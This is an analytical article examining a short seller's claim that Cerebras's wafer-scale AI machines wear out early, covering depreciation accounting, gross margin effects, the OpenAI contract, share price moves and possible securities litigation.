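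The change did make profits look better, which is Culper's explanation for it, but it added little to gross margin in the accounts that investors saw before the listing. Only $12.7 million of the $34.5 million of depreciation in 2025 counted towards the cost of revenue. Most of the rest went to research and to sales and marketing, which gross margin excludes. If Cerebras had used the midpoint of the old range (2.25 years) instead of the new one (4 years), the $12.7 million would have been about $22.6 million, and the 2025 gross margin would have been 37% instead of 39%. Management knew that depreciation was about to grow, so making profits look better remains a possible motive.

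The move into cloud services seems the best explanation, but it doesn't answer Culper's main charge. It shows why Cerebras wanted to use its machines for longer, but doesn't show whether they will last that long.

### What the accounting rules require

US accounting rules let a company revise a useful life when its expectations change. The company applies the new life from then on and does not restate earlier years' results. Because a new useful life also affects later years, the company must disclose how much the change altered profit and earnings per share, unless the amount is too small to matter.

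Suppose a $1 million machine has a three-year life, and after one year the owner extends it to five. The owner has already charged $333,000 and spreads the other $667,000 over the remaining four years, so the yearly charge falls by half, to $167,000.

Under accounting rules, a company makes an error if it overlooks or misuses facts it had when it made an estimate, and it must correct its earlier accounts if the error is large enough. Cerebras's estimate of 3 to 5 years would be an error if its own records already showed machines wearing out after two. If Cerebras had few records and the estimate later proved too long, it would only have to shorten the estimate and record higher depreciation from then on.

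Neither the note on accounting policies nor the one on property and equipment gives a dollar effect for the change. That may be legitimate, because Cerebras could have applied the longer lives only to new purchases, in which case it revised no estimate for equipment it already owned. The amount may also have seemed too small to disclose. At the end of 2024, its data centre and computer equipment had cost only $49.8 million. Moving all of it from 2.25 years to 4 would have cut depreciation by about $10 million a year, compared with an operating loss of $146 million in 2025. An auditor could reasonably have argued for or against disclosing that amount.

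When Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years in 2025, it told investors that the change would cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. A similar disclosure from Cerebras would have settled much of this part of the dispute.

The rules also require a company to write equipment down if it no longer expects to earn back the equipment's remaining cost. Cerebras found no need for such a write-down in 2024 or 2025. This is weak evidence against widespread early failure among its own machines, but most of them were less than a year old at the end of 2025.

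### A machine that earns $1 million a year

A simple case shows how strongly gross margin depends on the estimate. A machine costs $1 million, brings in $1 million a year, and needs $300,000 a year for power, rent and staff. Its gross margin is

(revenue − other costs − price ÷ useful life) ÷ revenue.

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | $667,000 | 3% |
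| 2 years | $500,000 | 20% |
| 3 years | $333,000 | 37% |
| 4 years | $250,000 | 45% |
| 5 years | $200,000 | 50% |

The margin changes most when the assumed useful life is short. Extending the life from two years to three adds 17 points to the margin, compared with 5 points for extending it from four years to five. Culper and Cerebras disagree about the shorter lives, where each added year has a larger effect on the margin.

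The estimate of useful life affects how much profit is reported each year, but not the total. If the machine fails after two years, it has made $400,000 under either of two estimates. An owner who assumed two years reports a profit of $200,000 each year. An owner who assumed four years reports a profit of $450,000 in the first year and a loss of $50,000 in the second, when the owner has to write off the half of the price not yet depreciated.

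Fast growth can hide such losses. Suppose a company buys 100 of these machines in its first year, 300 in its second and 900 in its third. It depreciates them over four years, but each one fails after two. In the third year it has 1,200 machines running, which earn $540 million after costs and depreciation, and it writes off $150 million for the 300 that fail. It reports a margin of 32.5% after the write-off, although each machine earns only 20% over its life. The reported margin falls to 20% only when growth stops.

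### Cerebras's margins in 2026

Cerebras publishes two versions of its gross margin, both of which count depreciation as a cost. One follows US accounting rules (GAAP). The other, which Cerebras calls core, leaves out payments in shares, some costs that it passes on to customers, and the cost of warrants it has given to customers, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares.

GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026) gives the first-quarter margin below, and Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives the third-quarter margin. The last row adds back the warrant cost and excludes revenue that covers passed-on costs, assuming Cerebras makes no profit on it.

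| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue, millions | $193.4 | $180.1 | $210.8 |
| Share from cloud and other services | 43% | 70% | 67% |
| Warrant cost, millions | $2.1 | $44.3 | $36.4 |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Margin with the two adjustments | 46% | 33% | 34% |

More than half of the fall in the GAAP margin after the first quarter therefore comes from warrants and passed-on costs. Payments in shares, which jumped when the company went public, account for some of the rest. Without those payments, the second-quarter margin was 41%. Yicai compares the third quarter's 20% with an analysts' estimate of 35.7%, but the analysts may well have been estimating a measure closer to the core margin.

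Early failures are not needed to explain the fall either. The cost of providing cloud and other services rose by $59 million between the first and second quarters, more than all of Cerebras's depreciation for the half-year. Rent is a likelier cause. The part of Cerebras's lease costs listed in its cash-flow statement rose to $39.1 million in the half-year, from $5.9 million a year earlier. In June, Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, had already blamed a shortage of data centre space for squeezing margins.

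If Cerebras had used the midpoint of its old useful-life range, depreciation in the first half would have been about 78% higher, or $33 million more. The effect on gross margin depends on how much of that belongs in the cost of revenue. In 2025, 37% of depreciation did, and the share is probably higher now that the cloud business is larger. The table shows the effect on gross margin if 37% or all of the extra depreciation is included in the cost of revenue. Third-quarter depreciation is assumed to be $35 million, above the first-half average of $21 million a quarter, because Cerebras had much more equipment by then.

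| | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Core revenue, millions | $401.2 | $230.9 |
| Depreciation, millions | $42.6 | $35 (assumed) |
| Extra depreciation with the old range, millions | $33 | $27 |
| Loss of core margin if 37% is in cost of revenue | 3 points | 4 points |
| Loss of core margin if all of it is | 8 points | 12 points |

Culper is therefore right that the change "inflated" first-half margins, if the word means only that it raised them. Even on the high estimate, Cerebras's core gross margin without the change would have been more than 30% in the second quarter, so the reported profit did not depend wholly on the new range. The estimates are also slightly too high, because some of the depreciation is on machinery and building work, whose useful lives did not change.

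The effect has been modest partly because Cerebras had not yet begun to depreciate much of its equipment. Depreciation starts when equipment is ready for use, and at the end of 2025 a third of the company's property and equipment, measured by cost, was still under construction. Its net property and equipment then more than doubled in six months, to $987 million. If $700 million of that goes into service as machines, the yearly depreciation on them will be $175 million with a useful life of four years, or $311 million with one of 2.25 years.

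Cerebras (2026) forecast a full-year core gross margin of 38–41% in its first-quarter results and raised the forecast to 41–43% in August. Levi & Korsinsky report that Robert Komin, the finance chief, then said the margin would trend towards 60% or more in 2027. A 60% margin would require costs to fall from about 58% of core revenue to 40%. Cerebras might manage this by using its rented space better and getting more work from each CS-4, but a long useful life makes it much easier.

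Reaching the target would not show that the machines last, because most of those running in 2027 will be less than two years old. If Culper is right, most of the write-offs would come in 2028 and 2029.

### Who pays for an early failure

Suppose a machine costs Cerebras $250,000 to build and fails after two years. If Cerebras sold it for $500,000 with a one-year warranty, the buyer bears the loss and Cerebras keeps its $250,000 profit. If Cerebras runs the machine itself, it loses the machine's future income and has to spend another $250,000 to replace it.

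Some machines fall between these cases. Customers own them but pay Cerebras to run and maintain them, sometimes in data centres that Cerebras rents. The prospectus's description of this service does not say who buys a new wafer when the old one is beyond repair and out of warranty.

Early failures would also eventually hurt hardware sales, because a customer whose machine failed after two years would want a lower price or a longer warranty on the next one. Since the 2024 draft, the longest warranty Cerebras mentions has risen from two years to five, and its longest support contract from three to five. Cerebras raised its estimate of useful life along with these commitments, which would cost it money if the machines failed early. This is modest evidence that the company believes its own estimate.

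A quickly growing share of Cerebras's revenue comes from machines it runs itself. Hardware's share fell from 73% in 2024 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in 24/7 Wall St. In June, *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* (Kansal, 2026) forecast roughly that split for the whole year.

### What Cerebras owes OpenAI

The agreement with OpenAI puts most of this risk on Cerebras. The two companies signed it in December 2025 and announced it in January. Cerebras values it at more than $20 billion. OpenAI has committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity and has an option on another 1,250 by the end of 2030. It also lent Cerebras about $1 billion to help build the capacity, and received warrants.

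For the first 250 megawatts, the contract price includes costs that Cerebras passes on, such as rent, power, security and building improvements. The prospectus does not list the machines among these costs. If a wafer fails, Cerebras presumably has to replace it out of the money OpenAI has already agreed to pay.

At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted work still to deliver, much of it for OpenAI. It expected to record 15% of this as revenue by the end of 2027, 43% in 2028 and 2029, and the remaining 42%, about $10 billion, after that. A machine that starts a four-year term at the end of 2027 must last until the end of 2031 or be replaced before then.

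The prospectus's accounting note on the agreement does not specify how much downtime OpenAI must tolerate or when it may end the contract. Cerebras lists failure to meet its obligations to OpenAI as a business risk. It also records cloud revenue only as it provides the service, so it could lose revenue if capacity is out of order for long, even without a penalty.

By a rough calculation, a full set of replacement wafers would cost Cerebras at least $3.5 billion, and perhaps $7 billion. If four-fifths of the 750 megawatts reaches the wafers and each CS-4 wafer uses 43 kilowatts, Cerebras would need about 14,000 of them. Xie and colleagues' price for a large group of CS-3s works out at $500,000 or more per machine, and they expect a CS-4 wafer to cost about the same. The lower estimate assumes that Cerebras pays half that price, because its hardware cost it about half of what customers paid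 in 2025. The higher estimate assumes that $500,000 is closer to Cerebras's own cost.

For a four-year contract, Cerebras needs one set of wafers if they last four years and two sets if they last two. The second set would cost 17% to 35% of the $20 billion. A 60% margin leaves $8 billion for all costs, while two sets would cost $7 billion at the lower price and $14 billion at the higher price. Cerebras could hardly earn 60% on this contract if the wafers lasted two years.

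Cerebras might still make money. Replacing only the wafer and its connector should cost less than replacing the whole unit, and machines built in 2029 may be cheaper for the same capacity. The contract may also be worth well over $20 billion. ServerNews reports Culper's view that a two-year life undermines the whole business model. That view seems too strong at the lower price, but plausible at the higher one.

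### The argument over GPU lives

Investors were arguing about the useful life of AI chips before Culper published its claim. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that many large technology companies raised their estimates of how long their servers would last between 2020 and 2024. In 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its estimate again.

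Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks most of these estimates are too long. He argued that GPUs have an economic life of two to three years, while the big cloud companies write them off over four to six. By his estimate, using the shorter period would cut the companies' combined profits by more than $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers base the four-to-six-year period on how long they have actually used the chips.

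Jim Chanos, a short seller, made a similar case against CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs. According to AllMind, a site that summarises financial news, Chanos calculated that CoreWeave's depreciation implied a useful life of 7.5 years. Halving that life would double the quarterly depreciation charge and turn an adjusted operating profit of $200 million into a loss of $400 million, so the charge must have been about $600 million. CoreWeave's profit was far more sensitive to the useful-life estimate than Cerebras's gross margin has been so far, because CoreWeave had much more equipment in use relative to its profit.

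An implied useful life can mislead when a company is growing fast. Dividing Cerebras's average net property and equipment in the first half of 2026 by its annualised depreciation gives 8.4 years, but in its accounts Cerebras depreciates data centre and computer equipment over at most five years and other machinery over at most seven. Much of the gap comes from equipment that is not yet in use, so is not yet depreciating. Chanos's 7.5 years may be too high for the same reason.

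Cerebras's new range is cautious by the standards of this dispute, since even its upper limit of five years is below the six that some GPU owners use. Its old range was more unusual and was close to what Burry would recommend for everyone.

But Burry and Chanos are mainly worried about obsolescence. They expect new chips to do the same work so much more cheaply that nobody will pay much for the old ones. Owners can still rent out an old GPU for less or move it to less demanding work, but they can't earn anything from a cracked wafer.

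OpenAI has committed to buy computing capacity from Cerebras for years, so Cerebras can keep earning from a CS-3 or CS-4 after better machines appear, provided that the contract lets it keep using the old ones. Three to five years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long the machines will be worth running, though the contract doesn't ensure that they will keep working that long.

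## How much do a short seller's report and a falling share price prove?

Culper can profit from its short position within days, long before anyone could test its claim about the chips, which would take years. Cerebras shares fell from $119.31 on 27 October, the day before Culper published, to $112.56 on 28 October, according to Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman. A short sale between those dates would have made 5.7%, less the borrowing fee. One held until 10 November, when the shares closed at about $94, would have made about 21%.

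The second-hand accounts omit the size of Culper's position and whether Culper has closed it. ServerNews warns that Culper is hardly impartial. The same is true of Feldman and anyone else who owns Cerebras shares. An interest in the outcome is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

Culper also has something to lose. Institutional Investor's *Does Culper Research’s Christian Lamarco Have a Penchant for International Intrigue?* identifies Lamarco as the person behind Culper and says he has published dozens of reports since 2019. He works under his own name, so investors can remember his mistakes and his targets can sue him, as some already have.

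### Culper's record

Breakout Point, a firm that tracks short sellers who publish their research, counts seven companies that Culper targeted in 2026. Their shares had fallen by about 20% on average by 12 November, compared with 31% for the targets of all the short sellers Breakout Point followed that year. Since 2021, Culper's targets have fallen by an average of only 3% by the end of each campaign.

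T1 Energy accounts for much of the 2026 average. Its shares have lost more than 82%, which by itself would contribute about 12 of the 20 points. The table gives the cases that Institutional Investor describes, with share prices as of late November 2026.

| Target and date of first report | Culper's allegation | Shares since then | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Energy, January 2026 | An "American made" image hid Chinese supply and control | Down more than 82% | T1 disclosed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating its tax-credit disclosures and other accounting issues |
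| Nvidia, May 2026 | China still drove over 20% of its computing revenue | Down more than 25% | The chief executive resigned over a relationship that Culper had mentioned, then returned |
| Tecnoglass, August 2025 | Its founders helped a drug cartel with its finances | Down about 30% | The company and its founders call the claims fake and have sued; the case is pending |
| AppLovin, February 2025 | A major shareholder had hidden holdings and criminal ties (from a later report) | Up about 6% | The company and the shareholder deny it; the shareholder has sued and the case is pending |

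None of these is a clear success or failure. T1 comes closest to a success, but an investigation doesn't confirm an allegation. A falling share price doesn't either, and Tecnoglass's shares could have dropped for reasons unrelated to a cartel.

The Nvidia report helped Culper's reputation the most. According to CBS News, the 40-page report drew attention to chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, who is not a relative. The report, part of which Hedge Fund Alpha has reposted, connects her with Megaspeed, a company that Culper suspected of diverting Nvidia hardware. The relationship became a scandal six months after the report. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

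Culper noticed something important that most investors had ignored. But its main argument was about sales to China, and the scandal did not show that those sales made up more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue. A letter of 1 June on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites Culper's report in a footnote, which shows that people in Washington read the report but does not confirm its claims. Nvidia's shares rose on the day Culper published, so the first day's trading did not predict what followed.

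Ivan Cosovic, the founder of Breakout Point, told Institutional Investor that Culper builds its case on primary documents such as trade records, filings and corporate links. Such documents can support what Culper says about the useful lives in Cerebras's filings, but not its claim that the chips fail early, which seems to rest on users' accounts. Culper's Nvidia report also relied partly on unnamed people, including a single Megaspeed employee for the claim that Jensen Huang often visited data centres linked to Megaspeed.

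None of the four cases involves a claim about how long hardware lasts. They concern ownership, trade and money, which leave documents that can be checked. Culper's record is therefore a reason to take its reading of the accounts seriously, but a poor guide to whether it can judge wear in a wafer.

### Two studies of short selling

*Short and Distort* (2020), a study by law professor Joshua Mitts, looked for signs of manipulation in 1,720 attacks that pseudonymous authors published on mid-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded sharply. Mitts estimated the mispricing at more than $20.1 billion and attributed it largely to authors who traded options around their own articles. These authors could switch to a new pseudonym when investors stopped trusting the old one.

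Culper doesn't fit this pattern well. Lamarco publishes under his own name, which he cannot drop as easily as a pseudonym, and Cerebras shares kept falling for almost two weeks after the report. They later rebounded, but that was the day after the company published strong results.

Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou's *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010) is more favourable to short sellers. They found that short selling of companies that had misstated their accounts rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misstatement, so short sellers as a group seem able to spot bad accounts early.

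Karpoff and Lou started with companies that had misstated their accounts, so we can't use their study to estimate how often short sellers' targets are guilty, or the odds for Cerebras. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 4,100 companies have misstated their accounts, and that short sellers attack 90 of those and 5% of the 4,000 honest ones. Short sellers would have caught 90% of the offenders, but 200 of their 290 targets would be innocent. A short seller who is good at finding misstated accounts also may not be especially good at judging rubber connectors.

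### Most of the fall came before the report

Cerebras shares rose from the offer price of $185 to as high as $385 on their first day and closed at $311.07, according to CMC Markets' *CBRS Stock*, and by 5 June they were down more than 40%. They then recovered for a while, to about $262 in mid-August, going by the figures in *Mizuho Lowers Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Price Target to $300.00* (Edgeman, 2026). On 12 October they fell from $164 to between $152 and $155, according to *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Sets New 12-Month Low* (Byerly, 2026).

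The shares lost at least another fifth of their value in the two weeks before Culper published. At $119.31, they were already 36% below the $185 offer price. The $6.75 fall to $112.56 on 28 October made up about 9% of the total decline from the offer price.

It was also not an unusual day for this share. The table compares it with some other days, including the day before the third-quarter results, when the share rose (Ryder, 2026, *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock Price Up 7.9%*).

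| 2026 | Change in price | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Up 18% | Brokerages published their first ratings, most of them favourable |
| Late June | Down 10% | A shortage of data centre space was squeezing margins |
| 12 October | Down about 7% | No single clear cause |
| 28 October | Down 5.7% | Culper's report |
| 11 November | Up 7.9% by midday | Results were due the next day |
| 13 November | Up about 17% | Cerebras had raised its sales forecast and reported an adjusted profit |

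Dina gives one reason for the June fall, but investors had at least two other reasons to sell before Culper's report, both unrelated to wear. One was a report that OpenAI's fast mode runs on Nvidia chips, which raised doubts about how much Cerebras's largest contract would bring in. The other was that insiders became free to sell. Employees and early investors usually have to keep their shares for some months after a listing, and many more shares can come onto the market when that period ends. Nobody can say exactly how much of the decline each of these caused.

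The share price after the report is just as hard to interpret. Cerebras shares fell by another 17% between 28 October and 10 November, but Nvidia lost $450 billion of its market value over two days around the end of that period, as the scandal over its chief executive unsettled investors in AI companies generally. The fall in Cerebras shares may therefore not reflect slow acceptance of Culper's claims. ServerNews reports a fall of more than 14% over a week, but that week may have begun before Culper published.

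Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) reports that the shares closed 47.2% below the offer price on 12 November, which works out at about $98. The rise of about 17% the next day would have taken them to about $114, slightly above their close on the day of Culper's report. Investors were reacting to the deal with Microsoft and to a forecast of $940 million to $960 million in adjusted revenue for 2026, up from at most $890 million. Feldman also told analysts that a lack of land and power, rather than trouble making chips, had delayed deliveries to OpenAI. None of this concerned how long the machines last, so the rise is no better evidence for Cerebras than the fall was for Culper.

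### What a share price can measure

A share price reflects what investors believe a company is worth. If Culper's report was the only news on 28 October, the fall should roughly equal

rise in the probability that Culper is right × loss per share if it is.

The share price reflects only the product of the probability of early failure and the loss per share it would cause, so it can't be used to work out either one alone. Reuters' figures imply that Cerebras has roughly 240 million shares. If the only cost of a two-year life were a second set of wafers for the OpenAI contract, at the $3.5 billion to $7 billion estimated earlier, the loss would be about $15 to $29 a share. A fall of $6.75 would then mean that investors had raised the probability of early failure by 23 to 46 percentage points. If they thought early failures would ruin the business and take $100 off each share, the same fall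 would mean a rise of only 7 points.

Even a precise figure for the fall would measure investors' opinion. The only new failure records they had on 28 October were the user accounts Culper had gathered. Some presumably sold because they expected others to sell, which makes sense even for someone who thinks the report is wrong. Researchers who study such events usually subtract the movement of the wider market or of similar companies, but the law firms quote the fall without that adjustment.

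The share price could be evidence of how long the chips last if people who knew the failure rates were trading on that knowledge. Cerebras's engineers and largest customers are the most likely to know them, but securities law restricts trading on inside information, and an outsider cannot tell their trades from anyone else's.

### What the analysts said

No bank analyst's assessment of Culper's claims has turned up, and the published ratings predate them. In June, Morgan Stanley set a price target of $250, Wedbush $270, and UBS and Needham $300 each, according to CMC Markets. Mizuho cut its target from $310 to $300 in August but still expected the shares to beat the market. By 28 October the share price was less than half the lowest of these targets.

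The analysts were therefore much too optimistic about the price, at least over the first few months, but they may still have been right about the hardware. The reasons CMC Markets quotes concern demand for fast AI and Cerebras's lead over its rivals, not durability. Some of these brokerages may also have had a conflict of interest, because they published as soon as a post-listing quiet period ended, and such periods apply to banks that helped sell the shares.

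Investors had doubts about the business that analysts could examine without inspecting the hardware. Wheatley notes that the order backlog grew only slightly, from $25 billion in August to $26 billion, despite new deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, so investors could still worry that these deals were small.

### Law firms looking for clients

The law firm Levi & Korsinsky published its *Cerebras Systems Investigation Notice* (2026) on 29 October, one day after Culper's report. It published another notice on 4 November, the same day that Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman published theirs. Both firms call their work an "investigation", but a law firm has no power to demand documents from Cerebras at this stage. Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman ask readers who know relevant facts to get in touch. Neither firm reports any findings of its own, and both label their November notices as attorney advertising.

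The law firms have good reason to hurry, because a firm that has already signed up an investor with a large loss has a better chance of running the case. In an American class action over shares, one investor or group leads the case for everyone else, and judges normally favour the one with the largest loss. Investors have 60 days to apply for that role after the first plaintiff announces the suit. Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman takes a share of any money recovered, so clients owe no fees if the case fails.

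A law firm's notice that it is investigating a company mostly shows that the company's share price has fallen. Pomerantz's *INVESTOR ALERT* (2026) announced an investigation of Cerebras on 25 June, just after the shares fell over data centre space and four months before Culper published its report.

No lawsuit or regulatory action against Cerebras over Culper's claims has turned up. But a lawsuit can be filed without news coverage, and the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential. Investors in T1 Energy, for example, learned of the investigation into that company from its own filing.

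### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Investors could use two main laws, and the choice matters a great deal. Under the general rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, a plaintiff has to prove that

- Cerebras made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors;
- it knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it;
- investors relied on the statement when they traded;
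- they lost money because the truth came out.

Feldman's remark in June that the thermal problems were "solved years ago" would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. To show that it was fraudulent, a plaintiff would need evidence that Feldman knew of widespread early failures. The best evidence would be in internal records, but the plaintiff's lawyers can't demand those until the complaint sets out facts that strongly suggest he knew.

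Investors who sue would also struggle to link their loss to the truth coming out. In a 2022 case about Nektar Therapeutics, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Cerebras has its headquarters, held that a short seller's report was not enough to show that link, because its authors were anonymous, stood to gain from a fall in the share price and disclaimed responsibility for its accuracy. A judge might treat Culper's report differently, because Culper isn't anonymous and interviews with users could count as new information, though Culper also stands to gain if the shares fall.

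The second law, Section 11 of the Securities Act, covers the registration documents for a share sale. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that Cerebras meant to mislead, only that the documents contained an important misstatement or omission. But the plaintiff must have bought shares that came from that sale. The words about "all workload scenarios" that Levi & Korsinsky quote come from a June 2024 draft, so they would help a plaintiff only if similar words appeared in the final documents.

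Cerebras did disclose a useful life of 3 to 5 years, but that figure is an estimate. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. The estimate could still be misleading if the company left out facts that undercut it, such as any records showing that most machines failed after two years.

The possible damages depend heavily on what caused the share price to fall. An investor who paid $185 and still held the shares at $112.56 had lost $72.44 a share. If that were true of all 30 million shares sold in the offering, the total would be about $2.2 billion. Cerebras could subtract any part of the loss that it proved had other causes. If only the fall on 28 October counted, the total would be about $200 million.

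Most such cases end in dismissal or a settlement, and neither would establish how long the chips last. Cerebras could also sue Culper for defamation, as Tecnoglass has done, but Culper would then be entitled to seek evidence that its claims were true. Either kind of case would help outsiders most by making Cerebras's failure records public, but that could happen only if the case got far enough for lawyers to obtain them and a judge did not keep them sealed.
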